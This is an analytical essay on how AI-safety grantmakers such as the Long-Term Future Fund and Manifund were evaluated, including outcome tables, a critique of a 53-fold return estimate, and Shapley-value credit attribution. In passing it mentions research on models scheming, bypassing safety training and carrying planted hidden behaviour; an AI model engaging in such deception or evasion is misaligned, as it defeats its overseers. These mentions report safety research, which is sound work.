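A senior safety researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's work was much more valuable because only Anthropic had produced enough evidence to make the method worth extending. Zhang included the objection, called it plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted that he lacked the expertise to settle it. Anthropic would presumably have done its research without the LTFF, so if the researcher was right, the fund deserves much less credit.

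Privacy remained a problem in the same period, when 25 grantees asked the fund to leave out their names and another 13 asked for no public report. Together they received more than a fifth of the money. Zhang had turned slightly against anonymous grants because he suspected that some people asked for anonymity only to avoid the annoyance of having a public funding source. At least one other manager disagreed.

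In 2023 a manager said the fund was also working on retrospective evaluations, particularly of grants that paid people to learn new skills, and hoped to involve outside groups to reduce bias. The manager said informal internal checks had been encouraging and expected to have data to share within months. Outsiders have examined some of the fund's grants, including those from 2018 and 2019, but the fund does not appear to have published a systematic review of its own.

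### From the last reports to the successor fund

The June 2024 report seems to have been the fund's last detailed payout report. In later posts, the fund mostly tried to show donors what new money would buy. *The Grant Decision Boundary* (2024) listed fictionalised applications that the managers had narrowly accepted or rejected. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, published that December, described the gaps the fund filled and estimated that $1 million paid for about ten person-years of work. Both posts could help someone decide whether to donate, but because the applications in the first were fictionalised, readers cannot check how those grants turned out.

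Administrative problems restricted the fund's work in 2025. It held a fixed application round early in the year. A reader of *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* found a notice on the application page that grants could not run past 31 August. EA Funds stopped due diligence and payments for all its funds from 1 June to 31 July, while EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism separated from their legal parent. Managers continued to evaluate applications, according to a staff reply under *EA Funds’ Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June − 31 July* (2025).

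This may help explain why the LTFF made only 20 grants in 2025, but it does not explain the missing payout reports. EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund had the same pause and still published reports for April to December.

The LTFF had about $3.7 million left when it closed in August 2026. Parikh, its last lead, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that about $2.8 million would go to existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope. Much of this was to pass through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had recently started where several funders share evaluators and split the cost of grants. The other $0.9 million went to the new Transformative AI Fund.

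Parikh did not try to assess how the fund's grants had turned out. Lowe Lundin, who leads the fund's successor, called the LTFF "highly impactful" in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* and noted that many people and organisations had received their first funding from it. This shows that the LTFF funded them early, but not that their projects went well.

Lundin's fund will keep the grants database and include private grants in its published totals. Its promised quarterly reports are meant to explain a representative selection of grants, and Lundin asked readers to judge the fund by those reports rather than by his launch announcement. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* already tells donors that the full-time team "sees thousands of applications and tracks their outcomes". The team is too new to have much of a record of tracking outcomes, but it should have more time for follow-up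 than Habryka and his part-time colleagues did in 2019.

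## Two outside evaluations of the Long-Term Future Fund

Two outsiders evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) while it was still making grants. In 2021 a researcher looked up what individual grantees had done with the money. In 2023 a charity that advises donors studied how the fund made its decisions, in order to decide whether to recommend the fund. Both kinds of evaluation are useful to donors, because good results from old grants may reflect the judgement of managers who have since left, and a careful process can still produce grants that achieve nothing.

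### What became of 23 grants

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) covers the grant rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, whose grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Ozzie Gooen suggested the evaluation while he and Sempere were exploring whether effective altruism projects should get more evaluation.

For each grantee, Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, then compared what he found with the reasons the fund had published. He did not have the applications. He contacted a few grantees but mostly worked alone, partly to keep the cost down and partly to see how much an outsider could learn without help.

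Sempere left out five grants, totaling $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. One was presumably the $20,000 grant that Gooen received in November 2018 for an online forecasting community. Sempere also did not want to use what people had told him before they knew he might evaluate them.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
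| Met expectations | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Fell short of hopes | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Failed | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (13%) |
| Too little information to judge | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |
| All grants evaluated | 23 | $803,650 |

### Six grants with almost no public trace

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations. The success rate depends heavily on what one assumes about the six grants with very little information available.

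| Assumption about the six | Successes by number | Successes by money |
|---|---|---|
| All failed | 11 of 23 (48%) | 41% |
| Drop them from the count | 11 of 17 (65%) | 63% |
| All succeeded | 17 of 23 (74%) | 76% |

The range is wider when measured in dollars than by number of grants because the six grants were larger. They averaged about $48,000, compared with about $30,000 for the 17 that Sempere could judge.

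He was at first inclined to treat silence as failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that people had apparently produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Counting all six as failures is therefore probably too harsh, though counting them all as successes would be very generous. If they did about as well as the other 17, roughly 15 of the 23 grants succeeded. Including the five excluded grants widens the possible range, which then runs from 11 of 28 (39 percent) to 22 of 28 (79 percent).

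Sempere's own summary was more negative. He wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate", which part of him found disappointing, but he did not show how he had calculated it. He may have counted only the grants that beat expectations and left out the six unknowns, which gives 6 of 17, or 35 percent. By that measure, a grant that did exactly what the fund hoped would not count as a success. Someone who remembered only the summary would think most of the grants had failed, but about two thirds of the ones he could judge had gone at least as well as expected.

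### What the ratings measured

Sempere published only two of his individual evaluations. One was of a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000.

Sempere assumed the fund had paid Miles the same amount each year and put the cost at 7 cents a view. (Two years at $39,000 a year, divided by 963,000 views, is closer to 8 cents.) Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon and probably some advertising revenue, so the fund deserved only part of the credit. Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap, and rated the grant "more successful than expected".

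That seems fair as a judgement about the videos, although one or two very popular ones could account for much of a nine-video average. It doesn't show whether the grant made AI safer. Sempere wrote that the deciding factor was probably whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, and that this was still uncertain.

The other example was a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for Kocherga, a community hub in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Kocherga's website was in Russian, so Sempere relied mainly on what Matyuhin told him. The grant had kept the hub running until 2020, when it became financially independent. It had since moved online and ran 8 to 12 events a week with 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere rated the grant "as successful as expected", but thought the case for Kocherga's impact was much the same as three years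 earlier, so the rating mostly reflects the hub's survival.

Readers on the EA Forum had trouble interpreting the ratings. One asked whether Sempere was measuring grants against the fund's expectations, his own, or those of donors in general. He replied that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose in the fund's rationale, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. The managers had rarely written down a forecast, so he had to infer how much success they had expected.

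The same reader pointed out that of the 17 grants with enough information, six did better than expected, five about as well, and six worse. On this view, the fund had judged its grantees' prospects about right. That interpretation is reasonable, but the sample is small and the expectations were partly Sempere's own reconstruction.

Others disagreed about whether the results were good or bad. Sempere suggested that a low success rate might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. Another reader's first reaction was that the results were so positive that the fund must be taking too little risk, though this reader was not sure they would still think so after another hour's thought.

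The table can't settle this disagreement because its top row would include both a grant that did twice as well as expected and one that did a thousand times as well. As one reader noted, the results are consistent with a single grant having produced 99 percent of the impact, and that grant could even be one that fell short of hopes. Another reader wanted an extra category for grants that did extremely well, and thought the note-taking software Roam might belong in it.

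A reader also complained that a success rate means little if people can't see which grants the reviewer called failures, and asked for comparisons with other funders. Nobody had comparable figures for them, so it was unclear whether 11 out of 17 was a good score.

### Past work as a predictor

Sempere's most useful finding for a grantmaker was that people seemed to do significantly better if they had already done the kind of work they were applying to do. A commenter who had read the private version had a similar impression that people who had produced something valuable before went on to produce more, and stressed that having done valuable work was different from seeming prestigious.

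This is plausible, but Sempere gave no numbers for it, and his method may have exaggerated the difference because someone with several years of public work is easier to find on Google than a newcomer. Hindsight could also have influenced him. He told a reader that people with less well-defined research plans tended to do worse, then admitted that he might be calling some plans less well defined because they had failed.

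If the finding is right, a fund could wait for people to do unpaid work, see who does it well, and then pay them to continue. Sempere wrote that this model "has tradeoffs" but did not spell them out. One is that many people can't afford to do months of unpaid research. The model would also make the LTFF less useful to newcomers, who were a large part of the reason for having a small-grants fund.

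He wrote that grants for conferences and workshops had generally delivered what they promised. Individuals had done better than organisations, but the sample included few organisations. Only one grant had paid for someone to learn new skills, so he could say very little about that type of grant, which the fund itself later wanted to evaluate.

### Why the full version stayed private

Sempere also wrote a version that gave the evidence and his verdict on each grantee. He showed it to some of the fund's managers at the time, and some found it at least somewhat useful, but he decided not to publish it.

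He worried that a public evaluation would be stressful or unfair to people who had never asked for one. Researchers with nothing to show for a grant might already feel bad, and a negative review could lead others to treat them poorly. He thought most of them had taken a risky bet with high expected value and done nothing wrong by failing. He also considered his judgements fairly speculative, and a mistake could do disproportionate harm to the person being evaluated. But publishing would have helped readers understand the fund better, so he asked EA Forum users about the tradeoff.

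These are good reasons not to publish a stranger's failure based on a quick Google search. They apply less to organisations, or to grantees who agree to publication, as Matyuhin did. Sempere could also have asked grantees to correct his draft, which would have reduced the errors but added to the work he was trying to avoid.

Sempere mentioned that grantees sent reviews of their own work to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and imagined a streamlined evaluation that used them. Those reviews might have been an easier way to find out whether the six untraceable grants had produced anything. He was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done a similar project.

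EA Funds' executive director welcomed the review and suggested possibly paying $2,000 for any evaluation that got enough votes on the EA Forum, whatever it concluded. The director acknowledged that people could game this and did not want to reward reviewers for writing what the fund's managers wanted to hear.

### Judging how the fund chose

Giving What We Can encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities and recommends places to give. It generally relies on specialist evaluators and grantmakers rather than evaluating charities itself, and in 2023 it began to check whether they deserved this trust. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* covers six of them, including the LTFF.

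For each organisation, the researchers asked for documents, identified the questions most likely to change their decision, and invited comments on those questions before investigating them. They spent about ten working days per organisation, much of it on planning and correspondence. The LTFF had made several hundred grants by then, so the researchers could have examined only a small part of its record.

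They acknowledged that they had seen only limited information about the LTFF, partly because the fund was not set up for outside evaluation. They also declared conflicts of interest and a lack of direct expertise in the field. They evidently saw some of the managers' written reasoning, since they criticised it.

Giving What We Can decided to recommend the fund for three main reasons:

- The fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them.
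- It could use much more money, which made it more likely that extra donations would be cost-effective.
- The researchers knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks.

None of these is about what past grants achieved. Good applicants are a reason to expect good results, but a donor would still want to know whether the grants produced them. The fund did need money in 2023, when it was rejecting applications it would have funded a year earlier. But that is a reason to donate only if those applications were worth funding, and the evidence for that was mostly the fund managers' own scores.

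The researchers mainly wanted the managers to record more of their reasoning and make it better and more varied, and wanted applicants to get faster answers. They attributed the shortcomings in both areas to the fund struggling to keep up with a large increase in applications.

Bergal's account of the same period in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* supports this explanation. EA Funds had only one full-time employee, and five permanent managers left the LTFF during her time there, mostly to concentrate on other work. Such frequent turnover makes thin records a bigger problem, because a new manager may have nobody to ask whether an old grant was a mistake.

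### What "no clearly better option" meant

The third reason for recommending the LTFF depended on which other funds the researchers had examined. They had evaluated only one other in this area, Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, and had not yet looked at a similar fund run by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge. As they understood it, ordinary donors could not give through Open Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so those were not alternatives.

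The researchers had started with a stricter test, whether an evaluator "reliably" found the most cost-effective opportunities. Outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim to meet that standard literally. The researchers explained that they had meant that no other option they had evaluated should be clearly better.

In a question-and-answer session that November, Giving What We Can said that an evaluator's recommendations might be the best available even if its work had not particularly impressed the researchers. The only evaluator in a cause might just need to do well enough that someone with plausible values would prefer its recommendations to the best option in another cause. "Top-rated fund" sounds like a stronger endorsement than that, though the advice is sensible for a donor who has already decided to give to AI safety.

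One reader had assumed from the charity's messaging that the LTFF was at least comparable to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities based on detailed cost-effectiveness estimates. The reader changed their mind after looking at what the fund supported. The 2023 report's author, who had since left the charity, replied that someone who took the risk from AI very seriously would probably still want to give to the LTFF, even if they thought GiveWell's evaluations were better.

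Both have a point. As another reader suggested, the charity could have kept its recommendation and added a short note that the evidence was weaker. The report's author worried that such a warning might make people too negative about the funds.

### The parallel report on Longview's fund

In *Evaluation report*, Townsend (2023) evaluated the Emerging Challenges Fund, which made grants to reduce risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. He began with an unusually direct conflict of interest. Giving What We Can, which belonged to the same legal entity as Longview, had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to run it, and written its launch announcement and grant reports. The charity gave up this role partway through the evaluation.

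Despite the conflict, Townsend criticised his own employer, Giving What We Can, for leaving the case against a grant out of the public reports it had written. Longview's internal documents almost always discussed that case. He thought the LTFF published less information overall but was more even-handed in what it did publish.

Longview gave the researchers some private information on all of the fund's grants and nearly the full case for making several of them. The researchers also saw at least part of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations, and follow-up documents for several of these. Townsend described two grants without naming the recipients.

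The Emerging Challenges Fund had made one of these, in a technical field. Longview had consulted two well-qualified independent advisers and made some of the money conditional on the first year's performance. Townsend found no significant mistakes in the reasoning. But he did not know the field, so he had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises.

Longview had made the other grant several years earlier, outside the fund Townsend was evaluating, and had recorded forecasts of what the grantee would achieve. It had not thoroughly checked these forecasts in its follow-up documents, so the researchers checked them using public information and found that the grantee had performed at or above the level Longview expected. This is the only grant in the report for which Townsend described such a check, and he did not explain how the researchers had picked it.

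Longview could have made more checks like this possible. Forecasts were optional in its investigations, and it told the researchers that it verified them only when it renewed a grant. It would therefore not score even a careful forecast if the project ended after its first grant.

Townsend had another reason not to rely on the fund's past results alone. Other funders would probably have supported many of its projects anyway, so a donation might free up money elsewhere in Longview's network. He therefore also looked at Longview's other grants and how well it worked with other funders. He saw plenty of indirect evidence of cooperation but did not directly check any detailed example.

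He compared the two funds as follows.

| | Long-Term Future Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Typical grantees | Individuals and new or small projects | Larger organisations |
| Focus on AI | Greater | Smaller |
| Time spent on each grant | Less | More |
| Would others have paid? | Less likely | More likely |
| How it set the bar | Scores and a threshold | Informal ranking of options |
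| Need to improve its process | Greater | Smaller |

Townsend thought that Longview had the better process but did not conclude that its grants were more cost-effective. Townsend was probably right not to, because a $20,000 grant to an unknown researcher with no other source of money could do more good than a well-investigated grant to an organisation with several willing funders. The researchers could not justify preferring either fund and recommended both.

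### Three years without a new evaluation

After the 2023 evaluations, Giving What We Can set up a pooled fund for catastrophic risks and divided its money equally between the LTFF and Longview's fund. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists payments to each fund totalling about $725,000, £216,000 and €61,000 by July 2026, or a little over $1 million altogether.

The LTFF received roughly $650,000 from the pooled fund in 2025. This was a lot of money for the LTFF in its last years, as its own grants that year totalled $1.2 million. Part of the $650,000 came in a catch-up payment in December, which included money that EA Funds' merger with the Centre for Effective Altruism had delayed from earlier months.

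By then the evaluation was two years old, and the LTFF was much smaller than when the researchers studied it. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (Giving What We Can, 2025) listed both catastrophic-risk funds among the next priorities for re-evaluation, but that year's round covered only GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute, which recommends charities by their effect on wellbeing. Both funds announced their closure in 2026, before anyone had re-evaluated them.

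Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) says the charity had hoped to complete several evaluations in this area in 2026. Of the eight evaluators it approached, only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. Donations made to the pooled fund since October are on hold until there are new evaluations. If none of the candidates is good enough, the researchers expect to choose grantees themselves with help from experts.

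The LTFF's recommendation does not pass to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can says the new fund needs a fresh evaluation, most likely in early 2027, because it has new managers and a somewhat different remit. The fund will be only a few months old by then, and few of its grants will have produced results, so the researchers will again have to judge it mainly by how it makes decisions. Giving What We Can does consider it a good sign that the LTFF's managers gave the new fund money they could have granted themselves.

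## Manifund's 2026 account of its most successful grants

Manifund has asked donors to judge its grants by the results of the best ones, whereas Giving What We Can judged the Long-Term Future Fund mainly by how it made decisions. In 2026 Manifund sought $2 million to $5 million for another year of regranting. It argued that, under hits-based giving, a few big successes are enough to show that the programme is worthwhile.

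### How regranting works

Manifund raises money from donors and divides it among regrantors, who mostly work in AI safety. The FTX Future Fund tried the same model in 2022. Manifund started its programme in 2023, funded mostly by $1.5 million from an anonymous donor. In its review of that year, Manifund said the donor chose five well-known regrantors, with budgets of up to about $400,000. Manifund chose another eleven, many with little experience of making grants, and gave them about $50,000 each.

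Regrantors publish their reasons for each grant. Manifund can veto a grant but mostly defers to the regrantor, and the money can arrive within a week. Regrantors may fund their own projects, though Manifund examines these more closely. Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, shows 331 grants worth a total of $5.1 million to 201 projects.

### Six successes

The 2026 post describes six successes, all from regrants that began in 2023 or January 2024. This table lists the later events as Manifund reports them.

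| Recipient | Regrants | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 | Merged into Resolution, which received $160 million |
| Rob Long | $7,200 | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2 million |
| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom | $2,500 and $25,000 | Built widely used tools for studying the inside of AI models |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | Became the standard test in its subfield |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | Grew from a part-time newsletter to five full-time staff |
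| Apollo Research | $335,000 | Grew from eight people to about forty |

The evidence that Manifund made a difference is probably strongest for Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Joel Becker, a regrantor, funded Long for five weeks so that he could do research instead of applying for jobs. Becker wrote in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that Long would not have asked for funding without him. Eleos later assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, in what Manifund calls the first officially commissioned evaluation of this kind.

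The evidence is weaker for Apollo, which tests AI models for scheming. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had already given Apollo about $2 million, which Manifund admits makes the regrants less exciting. Manifund still estimates a roughly tenfold return, based on a guess that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026.

The WMDP grant paid consultants to help write roughly 3,600 questions that test for knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Researchers use the questions to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a trained model. This use is better evidence of the grant's success than money raised, though it doesn't show how much safer any model became.

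### The Timaeus calculation

Timaeus studies developmental interpretability, which tries to explain how structure forms inside a neural network during training. In 2023 its founders asked for funding to spend six months testing whether the approach was viable. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who had mentored one of the founders, gave $100,000 from his regranting budget, and three other regrantors gave the rest.

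Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats this money as if it had bought shares in a start-up:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors and $455,000 from SFF.
2. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new organisation that also drew researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million.
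3. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20 percent of that grant, or $32 million.
4. Dividing $32 million by $599,700 gives a 53-fold return.
5. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund gives as its entire regranting budget to date.

Nobody bought or sold any shares, and Manifund received no money.

The calculation treats all the donations in a year as one funding round and assumes that each year's donors buy the same share of the organisation's impact. If that share is a tenth, the $599,700 donated in 2023 values Timaeus at about $6 million, and Coefficient's $32 million values Timaeus's part of Resolution at $320 million, which is 53 times as much. The ratio is the same for any constant share. If Coefficient's money bought twice as large a share as the 2023 donations did, the return would be half as big.

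The result also changes a lot with other reasonable assumptions.

| Assumption | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|
| Manifund's own | $7.6M |
| Timaeus deserves half of the $160M | $19M |
| Timaeus deserves a tenth of it | $3.8M |
| Timaeus deserves 20%, but only the base grant counts | $5.2M |
| Manifund's own, but later rounds dilute early donors | $3.9M |

Manifund calls giving Timaeus 20 percent of the credit conservative because about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. Resolution lists seven founders, four of them from Timaeus. But when Coefficient announced the grant, it described Resolution as an organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the AI Security Institute. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14 percent of the credit, the imaginary stake would be worth less than the regranting budget.

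Only $108 million of the grant is a base amount. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. On the base amount alone, Manifund would roughly break even.

The last row of the table is about dilution. Companies usually issue new shares when they raise money, which reduces the percentage that early investors own. If Timaeus had raised money this way in 2024, 2025 and 2026, selling a 20 percent stake each time, the 2023 donors would have kept about half of their original percentage.

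### What later funding measures

Even if its assumptions were all correct, the calculation would measure only how much later funders were willing to pay. Coefficient's grant pays for future work, in which Resolution plans to speed up alignment research, partly by automating it, or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. If Manifund counts the grant as proof that its 2023 money reduced risk, it treats what Coefficient hopes Resolution will achieve as already achieved. Coefficient could then cite the growth of organisations like Timaeus as evidence that early funding works, without anyone having checked whether the research made AI safer.

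Share prices have a similar problem, but an investor who overpays for a start-up loses money if customers never appear. Coefficient would get no such signal if it overpaid for Resolution. Coefficient was also Resolution's only initial funder, so the $32 million reflects one funder's opinion.

Part of the 53-fold rise may have little to do with Timaeus. Coefficient expects to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as it did in 2024, so an organisation could attract much more money without becoming any more promising. A fairer calculation would compare Timaeus with other groups that were the same size in 2023.

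Manifund had earlier made a more modest claim about the same grant. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson wrote in 2025 that Timaeus would probably have received its other funding anyway, but that the regrants let it start several months sooner. Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders, agreed about the earlier start and was "pretty sure" that the regrantors' public support had also helped Timaeus win money from SFF and others. A few months and some credibility could be very valuable, but the start-up calculation doesn't estimate their value. It gives the regrantors almost a quarter of the return because they supplied almost a quarter of the money in 2023. Dividing the credit formally, for example with Shapley values, would also require an estimate of what Timaeus would have done without the regrants.

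There is some evidence about the research itself. Richardson thought Timaeus had shown that its approach was worth pursuing, though he said he was not well placed to judge its chances. Timaeus later asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 for four more projects and received $80,680. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) is candid about what happened:

- It did not do a planned study of a way to get around models' safety training.
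- It did not build a detector for hidden behaviour planted in a model, though other researchers succeeded with a similar idea.
- It left its main work on evaluations unpublished, and some of the ideas went into a later paper with different funding.
- Its work on deceptive alignment led to a position paper and further research.

This is a reasonable outcome for a team that received 12 percent of what it asked for. Timaeus's few-paragraph account is far more informative about the research than the 53-fold figure.

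Manifund still has reasons to count dollars. It thinks that donors who spot good projects early get too little influence afterwards, and that funders often wait for one another to pay, which delays projects when a few months could matter a great deal. A measure that rewards early donors might help with both problems. The $160 million from a funder with specialist staff is also at least some evidence that Timaeus's team is good.

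Manifund began as an attempt to build impact markets, in which investors fund a project early and receive a share of any prize that a later funder awards for the results. Coefficient's funding of Resolution differed from such a prize because it paid for work that Resolution had yet to do. In *What happened to impact markets*, Manifund co-founder Austin Chen concedes that small tests did not prove the idea's value. He now hopes to persuade donors with calculations in "fake dollars".

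### What the list of successes leaves out

A few successes could justify the whole programme, unless other grants did serious harm. Richardson worried that a $200,000 regrant to Epoch AI for a new benchmark might have sped up AI development, and a list of successes omits cases like this.

The six entries cover seven of the 201 projects and about 15 percent of the money. In the earlier example of two funds, the good fund would average about ten hits from 201 equal grants and the poor one about four. Even if everyone agreed that all seven projects were hits, a donor could infer little from that number about which of the two funds they were looking at.

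The account omits a $400,000 regrant from Leopold Aschenbrenner, which was larger than the total for any of the six entries. It paid for computing power and other costs for researchers mentored by Ethan Perez of Anthropic. Aschenbrenner initially gave $200,000 and doubled it after seeing two months of progress, and Manifund highlighted the grant in 2023. The work may have gone well, but a donor would want to know what the programme's largest grant had produced.

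The 2026 post also omits Richardson's criticism of another regrant by Dan Hendrycks, who made the WMDP grant. That regrant gave $250,000 to a project at his own organisation. Hendrycks objected that the WMDP grant would be a better example because it was similar and had had more time to show results. He seems to have been right about its value, but the success of a project that a regrantor is already involved in shows little about his ability to find good projects run by other people.

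Becker's account covers all eight of his 2023 grants. Only two of these, Long and ChinaTalk, appear among Manifund's successes, but he still stood by most of the eight. Part of his evidence was that other funders had later supported most of them, a measure Manifund also used.

Readers can check the programme more thoroughly using the dashboard, which lists regrants whether or not they succeeded. It gives the regrantor, the amount and often the reasons for each regrant, but not the results. Manifund has also built a database of AI safety funding, which *Announcing Trace* says covers more than 4,500 grants and 1,800 recipients. Some of its figures are rough estimates, but Manifund could use it to calculate returns for every early grantee, including those that never raised money again.

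Recent regrants on the dashboard also seem somewhat different from the Timaeus grant, so a donor who gives because of Timaeus may end up funding something quite unlike it. The largest recipient in the 2025 cycle was Forethought, a research group that received $365,000 from five regrantors. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, received $135,000. These may be excellent grants, but Lightcone was already well established.

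### Claude's ranking of the grants

Manifund also asked Claude Cowork, an AI agent from Anthropic, to rank its best regrants in retrospect. Manifund thought Claude did "a pretty good job" and included Claude's top five picks and its eighth in the list. Manifund does not explain in the post why it skipped numbers six and seven.

An AI agent can do part of this job well by searching for papers, new funding and job changes across hundreds of grants, which the LTFF's managers never had time to do. It could also compare each result with the original proposal, since Manifund publishes both proposals and updates.

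This approach misses work that left no public trace, a problem Sempere also had when he searched for the LTFF's grantees. Public records also don't show whether a project would have happened without the grant. Well-publicized successes will probably rank above less visible ones, and projects that raised a lot of money will probably rank above low-cost projects that achieved their goals and ended.

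Manifund's approval is weak evidence that the ranking was accurate. Manifund had already publicly praised Timaeus and ChinaTalk, and Claude may have relied on that praise. Claude, an Anthropic model, was also ranking grants that Anthropic employees had made. Nothing suggests that this affected the order, but Manifund could easily repeat the ranking with another company's model. It could also ask for the ten worst grants and have someone who knows the field check a random sample.

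FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* (2026) estimates the chances that projects will succeed with different amounts of funding. The projects include Evitable, a nonprofit that received a $5,000 regrant in February. Forecasts like these would be easier to score because anyone can later compare them with what happened.

### Larger budgets for regrantors who choose well

Manifund wants to use past results to decide who gets money to give away. Under its smaller plan for 2026, regrantors would start with $100,000 each and receive more if they made "exciting" grants. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* also proposes regranting budgets for successful grantees, including Hoogland and Long.

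The rule depends on recognising good grants, which Manifund often has to do before there are results. In 2023 it raised Hubinger's budget because he was unusually active, making nine grants while other well-known regrantors left much of their money unspent until the last weeks of the year. Manifund said at the time that it was "really hard" to judge regrantors' decisions, because they knew things about their fields that its staff did not.

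Even with perfect information about results, luck would matter a lot. Suppose ten good regrantors and ten poor ones each make ten grants, and, as in the two-fund example, each grant has a 5 percent chance of being a hit if the regrantor is good and a 2 percent chance if the regrantor is poor. About four of the good regrantors and two of the poor ones would have at least one hit. Rewarding only those six would raise the proportion of good regrantors, but would pass over six of the ten good ones.

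Shared grants make the records harder to interpret. Manifund cites Timaeus as a success for Hubinger and for the three regrantors who joined him. But Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* says two of them, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd, added money because of Hubinger's support. Choosing to follow him may have been wise, but it is a different skill from finding Timaeus.

If Manifund judges regrantors by their grantees' later funding, it also rewards them for guessing what Coefficient will like. Regranting is supposed to find projects that large funders miss, but by this measure a regrantor who backed a valuable project that Coefficient kept rejecting would look like a failure.

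Becker gave another reason for caution about larger budgets. He expected each regrantor's grants to get worse fairly quickly, because people start with the few excellent opportunities they already know about. Manifund similarly tells donors that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000. Yet its $5 million plan would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others. Three quarters of the starting budgets would therefore go to the proven regrantors, who may already have made their best grants.

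## How much of a result can be credited to one grant

In its Timaeus calculation, Manifund divided the credit in proportion to the money. That is easy to do, but a funder's share of the budget can be a poor guide to how much it mattered. If ten funders want to pay for a project, it will go ahead even if one drops out, but if only one is willing, the project depends entirely on that funder, even if the grant is small.

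Counterfactual impact and the Shapley value are more careful measures of credit, and they can give very different answers for the same grant.

### Two ways to calculate credit

Counterfactual impact is a subtraction:

Counterfactual impact = V(with the grant) − V(without the grant)

V is the value of everything that happens, measured by whatever the evaluator cares about, such as a reduction in the risk of catastrophe. An evaluator can observe some of what happened with the grant, but can only guess what would have happened without it.

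The Shapley value comes from game theory and is named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Imagine that the contributors to a project join one at a time, in random order, and each gets credit for however much the value rises when they join. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order. For contributor i out of n, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

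The sum runs over every group S of the other contributors, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of people in the group. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the people in S join before contributor i. The second is what i adds to S.

Suppose a researcher and two funders, A and B, produce a result worth 12 points. The project needs both the researcher and money. The table shows who gets the 12 points in each of the six orders in which the three could join, first if either funder could pay for the whole project and then if the project needs money from both funders.

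| Order of joining | Either funder is enough | The project needs both |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, researcher | Researcher | Researcher |
| B, A, researcher | Researcher | Researcher |
| A, researcher, B | Researcher | B |
| B, researcher, A | Researcher | A |
| Researcher, A, B | A | B |
| Researcher, B, A | B | A |

Shapley values credit each participant with the average value they add across every order in which the participants could join. A researcher and two funders could join a 12-point project in six orders. If the project needs the researcher and only one funder, the researcher adds 12 points in four of the orders, for an average of 8, and each funder adds 12 in one order, for an average of 2. If it needs both funders, all three participants add 12 in two orders and average 4. Counterfactual impact, which measures how much would be lost without a given participant, is 0 points for each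 funder in the first case and 12 in the second.

| | Either is enough: counterfactual | Either is enough: Shapley | Needs both: counterfactual | Needs both: Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 12 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Funder A | 0 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Funder B | 0 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 36 | 12 |

Suppose two funders support the same project. If either grant would have been enough, each funder has a counterfactual impact of zero, because the other would have paid. If the project needed both grants, the two funders and the grantee can each truthfully say that nothing would have happened without them, and their claims add up to three times the value of the result.

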